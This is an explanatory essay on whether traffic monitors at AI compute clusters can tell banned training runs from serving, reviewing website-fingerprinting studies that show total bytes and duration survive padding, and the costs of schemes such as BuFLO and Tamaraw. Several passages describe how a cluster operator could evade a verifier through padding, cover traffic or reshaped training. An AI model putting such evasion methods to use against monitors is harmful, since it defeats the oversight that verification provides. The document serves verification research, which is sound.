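# Total volume and duration as features that defeat traffic padding of AI clusters

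## Training, serving and what a network monitor can count

Traffic analysis means inferring what someone is doing on a network from the size, timing and direction of their messages, without reading them. It works on encrypted connections because, as *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) points out, modern encryption doesn't hide the length or number of messages. That paper studied web browsing, but the same method may help to check agreements about artificial intelligence by monitoring clusters of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network.

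Companies use clusters for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, or serving, which means running the finished model to answer requests. An international agreement might permit inference but forbid training runs above a certain size. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how one state could check that another keeps to such a rule. The operator runs the cluster and may be cheating, and the verifier checks for compliance. Scher and Thiergart assume the operator has the resources of a state and is willing to use them for evasion. The verifier would probably not rely on network traffic alone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification, including network taps (devices that copy the data passing along a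 link), power meters and other sensors, and whistleblower programs.

The verifier's task is hardest when the operator encrypts every link, because only the sizes and times of transmissions remain visible. However, nacicankaya reports in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that most leading AI chips still exchange data unencrypted, although Nvidia is moving toward encryption across its processors and the links between them. An operator can also store the keys to an encrypted link and hand them over later, unless the hardware hides the keys from the operator too. Still, few states would let a rival read the model weights and users' requests that travel over these links, and a verifier who only counts traffic would need much less access.

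### Gradients and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and compute a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. They then adjust all the parameters and start the next batch.

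Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, roughly estimate that a single chip would need more than three years to train even a fairly small model, of 1.3 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. So operators train many copies of the model at once, each on different text, which produces different gradients. If each copy applied only its own gradients, the copies would diverge, and the operator would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one. To prevent this, the copies combine their gradients before every update, which is called gradient synchronization.

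The size of that exchange depends on the size of the model, because each parameter has one gradient. With P parameters and s bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients is P × s bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, that is 140 gigabytes (GB). In standard training, the exchange happens at every update, which Scher and Thiergart estimate is about every 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Low-communication training makes exchanges less frequent by letting the copies work alone for many steps before they synchronize.

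Serving has no such step, since the parameters stay fixed. A pod is a group of chips joined by fast links and large enough to serve a model on its own. Two pods that hold the same model can answer different users without exchanging anything, because neither pod's answers depend on the other's work. Each pod only needs to receive requests and return tokens, which are small. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them.

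The KV cache stores intermediate values from the text a language model has already processed, so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. In the simple arrangement, the cache never leaves the pod. But some operators use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, so the cache has to move from the first group to the second. DeepSeek, in the set-up that nacicankaya takes as a model, used groups of 4 servers for prompts and 18 for answers. If the two groups sit in different pods, legitimate serving sends much more than tokens between them.

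### How chips divide the work

Data parallelism means running whole copies of a model side by side on different data, which produces gradient synchronization traffic. Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators also divide each copy among many chips. They have three main ways of doing this and usually combine them.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across chips, which must then merge their partial results. They typically do this twice per layer on the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and twice more on the backward pass, when the chips compute gradients.

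Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of a model on different chips. Each chip sends its activations, the intermediate values for every token, to the next chip. During training, the next chip sends back the gradients for those activations.

Expert parallelism spreads the parts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. These parts, called experts, are sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. At every expert layer, tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers and therefore makes 116 exchanges on each forward pass, plus more on the backward pass.

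Tensor parallelism normally stays inside a pod, and often inside a single server, because the exchanges are so frequent that a slower link would leave the chips idle. Expert parallelism usually stays inside a pod too. *HybridEP* (2025) reports that the volume and frequency of its traffic confine it almost entirely to high-performance clusters. However, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) notes that when operators spread experts very widely, some of the traffic moves from NVLink, Nvidia's short-range link, to InfiniBand, a network that connects servers. Pipeline parallelism can run within a pod or between pods. Data parallelism is the outermost layer, and *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training jobs large enough to extend across several data center buildings.

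Serving uses most of the same machinery as training. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) observes that inference largely repeats the communication of the forward pass. In the measurements of *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025), tensor parallelism sent the most data, with two merges per layer while the model was generating text, and pipeline parallelism sent the least. Heavy traffic between neighboring chips is poor evidence of training, so a verifier has to count traffic elsewhere.

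### Three places to count

There are three boundaries at which a verifier might count bytes.

The innermost links connect the chips within a single pod. Training and serving both send very heavy traffic over these links, much of it through short copper cables, which are harder to tap than optical fiber.

The pod uplink connects a pod to everything outside it. Scher and Thiergart would limit the uplink's capacity, on pods of about 128 chips, to a level that is enough for tokens but far too little for gradients. A count at the uplink is only useful if data can't leave the pod another way, so they also suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radio transmitters.

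The outermost boundary is the building's external connection, which carries users' requests, the model's replies and administrative access. It is the cheapest of the three to watch. For a unit of 256 chips generating 385,000 tokens per second, nacicankaya estimates about 0.77 gigabits per second of serving traffic, which an inexpensive network card could handle. The estimate allows 250 bytes per token because each token reaches the user inside a standard message format. That is more than a hundred times the 17 bits a bare token needs, so the measured volume of ordinary serving depends on where the verifier counts.

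The differences are much larger in training. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) lists the traffic from one step of training Llama3-70B on 128 chips, with four copies of the model each spread over 32 chips. The chips send 35.8 terabytes (TB) for tensor parallelism, 48 GB for pipeline parallelism and 840 GB for gradient synchronization. Chips commonly combine gradients by passing them around a ring, which moves 2(p − 1)M bytes in total, where p is the number of copies and M is the size of one set of gradients. With four copies and 140 GB per set, this gives 2 × 3 × 140 = 840 GB, which matches the listed figure.

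How much of this a verifier would count depends on where the pods begin and end. Suppose first that each copy has a 32-chip pod to itself, and then that a single pod holds all 128 chips:

| Boundary | Four pods of 32 chips | One pod of 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips inside pods | 35.8 TB tensor, 48 GB pipeline | 35.8 TB tensor, 48 GB pipeline, 840 GB gradients |
| Pod uplinks, all together | 840 GB gradients, plus training text | Training text only |
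| Building's outside connection | Training text only | Training text only |

The training text adds very little traffic. Scher and Thiergart calculate 278 kilobytes per copy per step for Llama 3.1 405B, from 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, four copies would take in about one megabyte while their chips exchanged more than 36 TB, and the operator could have brought the text into the building long before the run began. The same job can therefore be one of the heaviest or lightest loads a network can carry, depending on where the traffic is measured, so a volume figure means little without that boundary.

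The right-hand column of the table describes a realistic case. Google's pods can contain over 9,000 of its TPU chips, and nacicankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod, with no traffic crossing a tap placed between pods. If an operator instead divides the copies between two buildings, the gradients have to cross the connection between them, and that connection becomes busy.

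### What an operator can disguise

An operator who knows that its traffic is being monitored can try to change what the monitor records. Padding adds meaningless bytes or packets to real traffic. Dyer and colleagues examined schemes that lengthen each packet before encryption, for example to the largest size the network allows. They also examined schemes that split and pad packets until their lengths match those of a different web page. Cover traffic is entirely fake and is meant to make one activity look like another. For example, a cluster that is training a model might exchange fake requests and replies with an outside machine so that it appears to be serving customers.

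These methods can probably hide much of the detail. Training traffic has a recognizable rhythm. Avesani and colleagues describe short bursts at close to the link's full speed, separated by pauses for computation and repeated at every step. But an operator could cut the gradients into packets the size of a chatbot's replies and send them in a steady stream, filling the gaps with dummy packets. The verifier would then learn very little from the sizes of individual packets or the spacing between them.

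Coarse features, which describe a whole traffic record, are harder to disguise. They are the total bytes sent in each direction, the duration, and the number and size of the bursts. A monitor can measure them without seeing individual packets, and on the web they were enough to identify pages with high accuracy after padding. For a cluster, the total number of bytes matters most, because padding can only increase it.

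Let T be the number of bytes that a training run must send across a pod uplink in a day, and let S be the largest daily number that the verifier would accept as serving. Padding can only add bytes, so the uplink carries at least T. If T is smaller than S, the operator can pad the traffic to a plausible level, and the verifier cannot detect training from the total. If T is larger than S, padding cannot hide the training run because it only moves the total further above S.

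The operator then has to raise S or lower T. To raise S, the operator must persuade the verifier that serving naturally produces heavy traffic, perhaps by padding honest traffic from the first day of monitoring or by claiming to run a service that moves large files or KV caches between pods. A bandwidth cap, a fixed limit on bytes per second across the boundary, would prevent much of this. To lower T, the operator must change the training itself by synchronizing less often, compressing gradients, using larger pods, slowing the run or training a smaller model. Some of these changes may matter little to the operator, while others may defeat the purpose of cheating. The question for such an agreement is therefore whether padding alone can hide a training run or whether the operator must also shrink the run, and by how much.

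## How total bytes and duration identified padded web traffic

Early work on hiding web traffic focused on the lengths of individual packets, because a page with files of unusual sizes produces an unusual set of packet lengths. In 1996, Wagner and Schneier suggested adding random padding to each encrypted message. The widely used encryption protocols TLS, SSH and IPsec all allow some padding.

There was some evidence that padding worked. In 2006, Liberatore and Levine built a program that identified web pages from their packet lengths. When they padded every packet to 1,500 bytes, a common maximum packet size, the program's accuracy fell to about 7%. Dyer and colleagues give the accuracy before padding as 98% in one place and 68% in another, but the drop is large either way.

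The experiment showed that padding had stopped one attack, which relied on packet lengths, by making almost all the lengths the same. Dyer and colleagues set out to check whether something else in the padded traffic could still identify the page.

### The experiment

In this setting, a user sends all web traffic through an encrypted connection to a proxy, a server that fetches pages on the user's behalf. An eavesdropper records the encrypted packets on that connection but cannot see the address of the website. The eavesdropper knows that the user visited one page from a list of k candidates and tries to work out which. Researchers call this a closed world.

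Dyer and colleagues used two existing collections of traces. A trace lists the packets from one visit to one page. Liberatore and Levine had recorded 2,000 pages in 2006, and Herrmann and colleagues had recorded 775 pages in 2009. The median trace in the 2009 collection lasted 3.6 seconds and contained 256 packets and 235,687 bytes. The 2006 collection was noisier, with 29% of its traces lasting a second or less, compared with 6% in the 2009 collection, probably because many downloads had failed. The main results therefore come from the 2009 collection.

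For each trial, the researchers picked k pages at random and took 20 consecutive traces of each. They trained a classifier, a program that assigns traces to pages, on 16 traces of each page and tested it on the other 4. They repeated this with new random picks until they had about 131,000 test traces for each value of k, from 2 to 775. Accuracy is the share of test traces the classifier assigned to the right page.

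Each countermeasure was applied to both the training and test traces. This assumes that the eavesdropper knows which countermeasure the user has installed and can download the candidate pages with it switched on. Padding then has to make different pages look like each other, because making a page look different from its unpadded version is not enough.

They tested nine countermeasures. Two of them follow what the encryption standards allow and add at most 248 bytes to a packet:

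- **Session Random 255** picks one random amount and adds it to every packet in the session.
- **Packet Random 255** picks a new random amount for each packet.

Another five use more padding than the standards easily support. The maximum transmission unit (MTU) is the largest packet a network will carry, here 1,500 bytes.

- **Linear** rounds each packet length up to a multiple of 128 bytes.
- **Exponential** rounds each length up to a power of two.
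- **Mice-Elephants** pads short packets to 128 bytes and all others to the MTU.
- **Pad to MTU** makes every packet 1,500 bytes long.
- **Packet Random MTU** adds a random amount to each packet, up to the MTU.

The remaining two, which Wright and colleagues published in 2009, make one page imitate another:

- **Direct target sampling** draws a random length from the target page's packet lengths whenever the source page has a packet to send. If the drawn length is longer than the packet, it pads the packet. If it is shorter, it sends that many bytes and draws again for the rest.
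- **Traffic morphing** works in the same way, but takes its draws from a table computed in advance to reproduce the target's mix of lengths with as little padding as possible.

In each trial, Dyer and colleagues chose one of the k pages as the target and made all the others imitate it. Once an imitating page has no data left to send, both methods add dummy packets until its mix of packet lengths is close to the target's.

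### Classifiers that ignore packet lengths

They ran seven classifiers against these countermeasures, including three from earlier research. Liberatore and Levine's classifier counts the packets of each length in each direction, and Herrmann's uses the proportions of each length instead of the raw counts. The third, which Panchenko and colleagues published in 2011, combines packet lengths, packet order and total bytes.

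The other four were new, and they used only coarse features. Each is a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how likely the observed traffic would be if the user had visited each candidate page. For a trace with features Y, Bayes' rule gives

P(page | Y) = P(Y | page) × P(page) / P(Y).

In these experiments every page was equally likely in advance, and P(Y) is the same for all of them, so the classifier picks the page with the highest P(Y | page). It estimates that probability from the 16 training traces. If one page's traces all total about 240,000 bytes and another's about 300,000, the classifier assigns a new trace of 243,000 bytes to the first page. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

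The simplest of the four classifiers uses only the duration of the trace. Another uses only the total bytes sent in each direction. Dyer and colleagues call this the bandwidth classifier, although it measures an amount of data rather than a speed.

The third classifier uses bursts. A burst is a run of packets in one direction between packets in the other, leaving out the short acknowledgements that computers send to confirm delivery. In the paper's example, the user sends 100 bytes, the server replies with packets of 1,500 and 100 bytes, and the user then sends packets of 200 and 300 bytes. This makes three bursts, of 100, 1,600 and 500 bytes. The classifier rounds each one up to a multiple of 600, giving 600 bytes up, 1,800 down and 600 up. A burst from the server often corresponds to one part of a web page, such as an image, so the burst sizes give a rough list of the page's parts.

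Padding changes these numbers but preserves much of the pattern. If the user pads all five packets to 1,500 bytes, the bursts become 1,500, 3,000 and 3,000 bytes. An eavesdropper can no longer tell short packets from long ones, but can still see that one packet went up, two came down and two more went up.

The fourth classifier, VNG++, combines duration, total bytes in each direction and burst sizes. The name comes from "variable n-gram", because a burst groups a variable number of packets.

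### Results

With two candidate pages, a random guess is right half the time. Total bytes alone identified the page 98% of the time and duration alone 82%, even against the most effective countermeasures. This two-page test is the version of the task closest to a verifier determining whether a cluster is training or serving models.

With 128 candidate pages, a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers at that size, using the 2009 collection:

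| Countermeasure | Extra bytes | Packet lengths (Liberatore and Levine) | Total bytes | Duration | All coarse features (VNG++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 80% | 10% | 94% |
| Session Random 255 | 7% | 41% | 55% | 10% | 92% |
| Packet Random 255 | 7% | 81% | 77% | 9% | 94% |
| Linear | 3% | 97% | 80% | 10% | 94% |
| Exponential | 10% | 95% | 77% | 10% | 95% |
| Mice-Elephants | 39% | 85% | 72% | 10% | 92% |
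| Pad to MTU | 58% | 63% | 63% | 10% | 88% |
| Packet Random MTU | 29% | 46% | 65% | 10% | 88% |
| Direct target sampling | 67% | 25% | 41% | 10% | 80% |
| Traffic morphing | 50% | 31% | 43% | 10% | 86% |

The countermeasures cut the packet-length classifier's accuracy from 98% to as low as 25%, but cut VNG++'s only from 94% to 80%. A user who padded every packet to 1,500 bytes would send 58% more data, and an attacker would still have an 88% chance of identifying the web page they visited.

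Classification by total bytes alone was much less accurate with 128 pages than with two. Direct target sampling cut its accuracy from 80% to 41%, so the countermeasures hid part of the total. Burst sizes alone reached 69% against the same countermeasure, and adding total bytes and duration raised this to 80%.

The 2011 classifier from Panchenko's group, which also uses packet lengths and their order, reached 82% there. Those details gave it a small advantage over VNG++ on unpadded traffic, 97% against 94%, but padding removed most of it. Dyer and colleagues also ran naive Bayes on the 2011 classifier's features. Accuracy was similar against most countermeasures but fell from 91% to 59% against Session Random 255. They concluded that the choice of features matters more than the choice of algorithm.

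With all 775 pages as candidates, a classifier using only total bytes was 18% accurate against the best countermeasure, and VNG++ was 61% accurate. A random guess would be right about once in 775 tries.

The results were weaker on the 2006 collection. With 128 pages, VNG++ reached 76% accuracy without any countermeasure, 66% when every packet was padded to 1,500 bytes, and 50% against direct target sampling. Total bytes alone reached 27% against direct target sampling. These results are all far better than guessing, but the 80% figure depends partly on clean recordings.

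### Why totals survive padding

Padding each packet changes page totals too little to make most of them overlap. Dyer and colleagues describe it as adding noise to the low-order bits of the total, which are like the last few digits of a long number. Session Random 255 adds 7% on average, which would increase a 236,000-byte page to about 252,000 bytes. An eavesdropper might confuse it with a page that was already close in size, but not with a 500,000-byte page.

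Choosing the padding separately for each packet hides even less, because the random amounts average out. If a page sends 256 packets and each gets a random amount between 0 and 248 bytes in steps of 8, the average is 124 bytes per packet, or about 31,700 bytes in all. The standard deviation is about 74 bytes for one packet and 74 × √256, or about 1,200 bytes, for the total. The total therefore grows by nearly the same amount on every visit, and an eavesdropper who trains on padded traces learns to expect it. If the user instead picks one random amount and adds it to every packet in the session, the same page could gain anything from 0 to about 63,500 bytes. This probably explains why Session Random 255 cut the total-bytes classifier's accuracy to 55% while Packet Random 255 left it at 77%, though both added the same number of bytes on average.

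Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes removes the randomness. The total becomes 1,500 bytes times the number of packets, and that number is fairly consistent from one visit to the next. Two pages that send the same number of packets have the same total, which explains some of the lost accuracy. However, pages that send different numbers of packets still have different totals, such as 384,000 bytes for 256 packets and 450,000 bytes for 300.

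Traffic morphing matches the target page's proportions of packet lengths, but not its total amount of data. If 60% of the target's packets are 1,500 bytes long, about 60% of the morphed page's packets will be too. But a page with five times as much data as the target will still need roughly five times as many packets. Morphing also leaves the duration and the pattern of bursts mostly unchanged.

Morphing cut the accuracy of Herrmann's classifier, which uses only proportions, from 99% to 6%. It cut the accuracy of the 2011 classifier from Panchenko's group, which also uses totals and bursts, only from 97% to 89%. These results fit Wright and colleagues' suggestion that morphing would protect a user only from an attacker who looked at the features it targeted. Later work by Hayes and Danezis (2015), *k-fingerprinting*, also supports this. Their classifier used 150 features to identify 100 pages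 loaded over Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide who is talking to whom. It was 91% accurate with no countermeasure and 90% accurate against morphing.

To hide the totals completely, a user would have to add dummy traffic to every page until it matched the largest page in the set. Dyer and colleagues built a scheme called BuFLO that comes close to this but adds a lot of traffic.

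### Duration is a weak clue

Duration performed far worse than the other coarse features. Its accuracy fell from 82% with two pages to about 10% with 128 and 3% with 775.

Duration identified pages poorly because load time depends on the network and the server as well as the page, so it varies a lot between visits. The countermeasures did not cause the poor results, since duration did just as badly on unpadded traffic. Padding makes packets longer but has little effect on when the last one arrives, and morphing usually adds no more than 10 to 12 dummy packets in quick succession. The experiment simulated the padding on recorded traces, however, so it would not have captured any delay from sending larger packets over a slow connection.

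Li, Guo and Hopper (2018), in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*, give an example from Tor. Google's German home page took about 3 to 20 seconds to load and Facebook's took 5 to 20 seconds, so an observer learns little from load time about which page the user visited. But Google's page produced 700 to 1,000 packets and Facebook's produced 1,100 to 1,600, so the packet count distinguishes them.

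They also measured how much each feature reveals, in bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, so identifying one page out of 100 takes 6.64 bits. Total transmission time gave 1.21 bits, which is roughly like cutting 100 candidates to 43. The rounded number of outgoing packets gave 3.45 bits, the most of the 3,043 features they measured, which is roughly like cutting 100 candidates to 9. Tor sends data in 512-byte cells, so counting cells is almost the same as counting bytes.

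Hayes and Danezis found a similar order when they ranked features by how much each helped their classifier. The number of incoming packets ranked first, while transmission-time features ranked between 30th and 50th.

### Limits of the web results

Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that their setting favors the eavesdropper, who knows every page the user might visit and trains on traffic recorded under the same conditions. The traces leave out overlapping downloads, content tailored to a particular user, and caching, in which a browser reuses files from an earlier visit instead of downloading them again. The researchers defend the setting as a conservative test of security, but accept that attacks may do worse in practice.

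Several of these assumptions matter especially for totals. A cached image reduces the bytes in the next visit. Measuring a total also requires knowing where a visit begins and ends. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, point out that this is hard in continuous traffic, especially when several pages load at once. Pages also change over time. In a 2014 study by Juarez and colleagues, accuracy fell by 40% in less than ten days and almost to zero after 90 days.

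The closed-world assumption may be the one that most favors the attacker. In a more realistic test, Hayes and Danezis tried to detect visits to 55 pages while the user could also visit about 100,000 others. In one version, their classifier recognized 93% of the 1,650 visits to the 55 pages and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the 98,000 visits to other pages. That is about 1,530 correct flags and 3,140 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags were wrong. Training on more of the other pages raised the share of correct flags to 86%.

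For *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale*, Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues collected more than 300,000 pages and found that no existing method, including their own, could reliably identify a single page under realistic conditions. Identifying a whole website from its many pages was more feasible.

Dyer and colleagues' results probably overstate the protection from the two methods that follow the standards. They had no access to the data before encryption, so they simulated the padding that the standards allow by adding up to 248 bytes to each packet. A real TLS message can hold about 16,000 bytes, and the same padding would hide much less about its size. However, they did not test programs that create cover traffic by making fake web requests alongside the real ones, and they thought such programs might hide coarse features better than padding packets one at a time.

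### Coarse features in later attacks

Panchenko and colleagues note that the classifiers Dyer's team built from time, total bytes and bursts never beat the 2011 classifier. The Dyer team's classifiers matter mainly because they showed how much an eavesdropper can learn without looking at packet lengths. Panchenko and colleagues kept totals in their own attack, CUMUL. Its first four features are the numbers of packets and bytes sent in each direction. The rest are 100 samples of a running sum that adds the bytes that arrive and subtracts those that leave.

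A classifier may score poorly on padded traffic only because it uses the wrong features. This problem made padding look effective in 2006, and later researchers met it again with WTF-PAD, a countermeasure that inserts dummy packets into unusual gaps in the traffic. Li and colleagues report that none of the four classifiers in its original evaluation scored above 26%. Li's group raised this to 34% with its own set of features, and another group later reached 90%.

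Most recent attacks use neural networks, which learn useful patterns from the direction and often the timing of each packet. Cui and colleagues write that coarse features often still work when a countermeasure has partly hidden the finer ones, but have received relatively little attention in recent research. Only four entries in their table of attacks use coarse features, including Dyer's. That count understates the use of totals, because the survey puts the total number of packets in a separate category. A neural network that receives the direction of every Tor cell can also work out the total volume, since all the cells are the same size.

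## What it costs to hide totals

Padding every page to the size of the largest would hide the totals. Hiding the bursts too would require holding packets back and releasing them evenly, which makes pages load more slowly. Dyer and colleagues built BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator) to find out whether any scheme would work if the added traffic and delay did not matter.

### Sending at a constant rate

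BuFLO sends packets of one size at regular intervals in both directions. Three numbers control it:

- **d** is the size of every packet, in bytes.
- **ρ** is the time between packets, in milliseconds.
- **τ** is the minimum duration of the transmission, in milliseconds.

BuFLO holds real data in a buffer until the next packet is due, and sends a dummy packet if the buffer is empty. It stops once the page has loaded and at least τ milliseconds have passed.

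Dyer and colleagues simulated eight settings on the 2009 collection, with 128 candidate pages. The table shows the accuracy of the 2011 classifier from Panchenko's group in four of those settings. A random guess is right 0.8% of the time.

| Packet size (d) | Interval (ρ) | Minimum duration (τ) | Extra bytes | Added delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes | 40 ms | None | 93.5% | 6.0 s | 27.3% |
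| 1,500 bytes | 20 ms | None | 201.3% | 1.2 s | 24.1% |
| 1,000 bytes | 40 ms | 10 s | 129.2% | 6.0 s | 14.1% |
| 1,500 bytes | 20 ms | 10 s | 418.8% | 1.2 s | 5.1% |

The strongest setting sends 75,000 bytes per second in each direction for at least 10 seconds. Even a tiny page therefore produces 1.5 million bytes of traffic, about six times the size of the median page.

The minimum duration protected the user more than the faster rate did. Without a minimum, the faster rate more than doubled the extra bytes, from 93.5% to 201.3%, but cut the attacker's accuracy by only about three points. Adding a 10-second minimum to the setting with the fewest extra bytes raised them to 129.2% and cut accuracy by almost half, because pages that finish within 10 seconds then look the same.

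These results assume perfect timing, which is hard to achieve on a real network, and software that always knows when a page has finished. A real version would probably protect users less.

### How a constant rate still leaks

Every BuFLO packet has the same size and spacing, so an eavesdropper can learn only how long the transmission lasts. At all eight settings, Herrmann's classifier, which uses only the proportions of packet lengths, did no better than guessing. But at a constant rate, duration determines total bytes, so both leak whenever a transmission runs past the minimum duration.

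A BuFLO transmission can run past its minimum time in two ways. First, the website may still be producing data when the 10-second minimum ends. At 75,000 bytes per second, a page that needs 900,000 bytes takes 12 seconds and one that needs 1,050,000 bytes takes 14 seconds, so an eavesdropper can tell them apart. Second, the website may finish in time but produce data faster than BuFLO can send it. If 300,000 bytes are still in the buffer after 10 seconds, the transmission lasts another 4 seconds. BuFLO could avoid both leaks by closing the connection at 10 seconds, but large pages would then never finish loading.

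Dyer and colleagues note that a poorly chosen setting can help the eavesdropper, because slowing a transfer makes its duration more revealing. Load time is normally a weak clue, but at BuFLO's slowest rate of 25,000 bytes per second it depends mostly on page size. A page with 236,000 bytes of incoming data takes about 9.4 seconds on every visit, and one with 300,000 bytes takes 12 seconds.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Dyer and colleagues write in their text that the setting with the lowest overhead raised the accuracy of the duration-only classifier from 9.9% to 27.3%, but their table of results gives 27.3% as the score of the 2011 classifier and has no score for duration alone. The other classifiers that could use the total scored between 18% and 22% at this setting. Since BuFLO left few other features to use, duration alone would probably have scored in a similar range, about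 twice its usual accuracy.

### Rounding totals up to shared sizes

*A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) proposed a scheme called Tamaraw to fix BuFLO's main weakness, which is that it stops sending as soon as a long page is done. Tamaraw also sends packets at a constant rate, but it keeps adding dummy packets until the number sent in each direction reaches a multiple of a fixed number, L. Long pages of roughly the same size therefore end at the same total.

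In Tamaraw's main setting, packets are 750 bytes long and L is 100, so the incoming total is always a multiple of 75,000 bytes. A page with 235,687 bytes of incoming data needs 315 packets, which Tamaraw rounds up to 400, or 300,000 bytes. Every page that needs between 301 and 400 incoming packets ends at the same total. Tamaraw also sends outgoing packets less often than incoming ones, because browsers receive much more than they send. This saves some of the bytes that BuFLO wastes.

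To check how well each scheme hides totals, Cai and colleagues recorded 400 visits to the BBC's home page and made a copy of each with extra incoming packets at the end. They applied each scheme to both versions and tested whether a classifier could tell them apart. With plain padding to 1,500 bytes, the classifier reached 75% accuracy once the copies had 57 extra packets. BuFLO, even at its strongest setting, raised the number of extra packets needed only to 85, because many transmissions ran past 10 seconds. Against Tamaraw, the classifier never reached 75%, even with 180 extra packets.

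They then compared the two schemes on 800 popular websites, using a hypothetical attacker who can distinguish any two pages unless their traffic is identical. When each scheme added 199% extra bytes, BuFLO limited this attacker to 41.5% accuracy and Tamaraw to 3.4%. A stronger version of Tamaraw lowered accuracy to 0.4% but added 687% extra bytes. The test is harsher on BuFLO than Dyer's experiment was, because a real classifier also has to cope with pages that change from one visit to the next.

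### The least that any countermeasure must add

Tamaraw's totals are set without information about the pages it has to protect. Cai and colleagues also calculated the minimum traffic a countermeasure must add when the size of every page is known in advance. They considered an eavesdropper who looks only at total bytes. A countermeasure that defeats a more capable eavesdropper must also defeat this one, so it must add at least as much traffic.

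Suppose there are n equally likely pages and the countermeasure pads them to k different totals. Pages with the same total form a group. In a group of m pages, the eavesdropper guesses correctly one time in m. If each page is visited once, the eavesdropper makes one correct guess per group on average, so the average accuracy is k/n. To keep accuracy at or below ε, the countermeasure can have at most εn groups.

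The countermeasure cannot remove real data, so the shared total must be at least the size of the group's largest page. A group of m pages therefore needs m × s_max bytes, where s_max is the size of that page. The lower bound is the number of bytes needed by the most efficient division of the pages into at most εn groups. Cai and colleagues prove that the most efficient division always groups pages that are adjacent in order of size, and that randomizing the padding cannot reduce the average number of bytes any further.

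As an example, take three pages of 200, 250 and 900 kilobytes (KB), which add up to 1,350 KB:

| Pages padded to the same total | Sizes after padding (KB) | Sum (KB) | Extra bytes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 250, 900 | 1,350 | 0% | 3 in 3 |
| The two smallest | 250, 250, 900 | 1,400 | 4% | 2 in 3 |
| The two largest | 200, 900, 900 | 2,000 | 48% | 2 in 3 |
| All three | 900, 900, 900 | 2,700 | 100% | 1 in 3 |

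Grouping the two smallest pages gives the same average accuracy as grouping the two largest, with about a thirteenth of the extra traffic. But it leaves the 900 KB page fully identifiable by its size, and protecting that page requires padding at least one of the others to 900 KB.

Tamaraw rounds totals up to fixed multiples, and whether two pages end up with the same total is partly luck. Multiples of 300 KB give totals of 300, 300 and 900 KB, which makes the two smallest pages indistinguishable by total and adds 11% more data. Multiples of 225 KB give 225, 450 and 900 KB, which adds 17% but leaves all three totals different.

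Cai and colleagues compare how much traffic each scheme added for the 800 websites with the lower bound. Tamaraw's 199% was about 31 times the minimum for its level of accuracy, which puts that minimum at about 6%. Its 687% was about 7 times the minimum for a stricter level, which puts that minimum at about 100%. The second minimum is higher because an accuracy of 0.4% allows only three groups, so many pages have to grow a lot. An accuracy of 3.4% allows 27 groups, so each page needs to match only others of similar size.

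Real countermeasures will add more overhead than these minimums, because they must also hide the order and timing of packets, and page sizes are rarely known in advance. The calculation also assumes that each page has a fixed size, but only about half of the recorded pages had sizes that typically varied by less than 11% between visits.

*Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting*, another 2014 paper, by Wang, Cai and colleagues, described a defense that got closer to the minimum by using more information about the pages. Every page in a group follows the same sequence of packets. For example, a page whose packets go out, in, in and a page whose packets go out, in, out can both follow the sequence out, in, in, out, each sending a dummy packet in the position it doesn't use. The defense added about 59% to the traffic of 100 pages and capped an attacker's accuracy at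 10% for every page, at least for the recorded visits used to build the sequences.

On the same pages, Tamaraw added 96% overhead and held Wang's attack to an average accuracy of 9%. But the attack identified 16 of the 100 pages more than 20% of the time, and one page 60% of the time. The average understates the risk for someone who visits a page with few others of its size.

### Cheaper countermeasures under later tests

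Few users would accept pages that take several times as long to load, so researchers went back to looking for cheaper schemes. Mathews, Holland and colleagues, in *SoK*, tested nine of them against newer attacks based on neural networks. They recorded 200 visits to each of 95 websites over Tor, and trained each attack on traffic with the countermeasure switched on. The table shows six of the schemes:

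| Countermeasure | Method | Extra bytes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% |
| DFD | Lengthens each burst by a random percentage | 54% | 94% |
| FRONT | Adds fake packets at random times, mostly early in the visit | 48% | 82% |
| BiMorphing | Pads bursts toward the sizes typical of another site | 61% | 81% |
| Interspace | Adds fake packets according to partly random rules | 98% | 76% |
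| DynaFlow | Sends at a constant rate that it adjusts from time to time | 141% | 38% |
| TrafficSliver | Splits the traffic over five connections | 0% | 5% |

Several of these schemes looked much stronger when their inventors tested them. BiMorphing's inventors reported 19% attack accuracy, but they did not try neural networks. DFD's reported less than 15%, but they trained the attacker on bursts that all grew by the same percentage and tested it on bursts that grew by varying percentages. When Mathews and colleagues trained the attacker on the same kind of padding the user would apply, DFD gave almost no protection.

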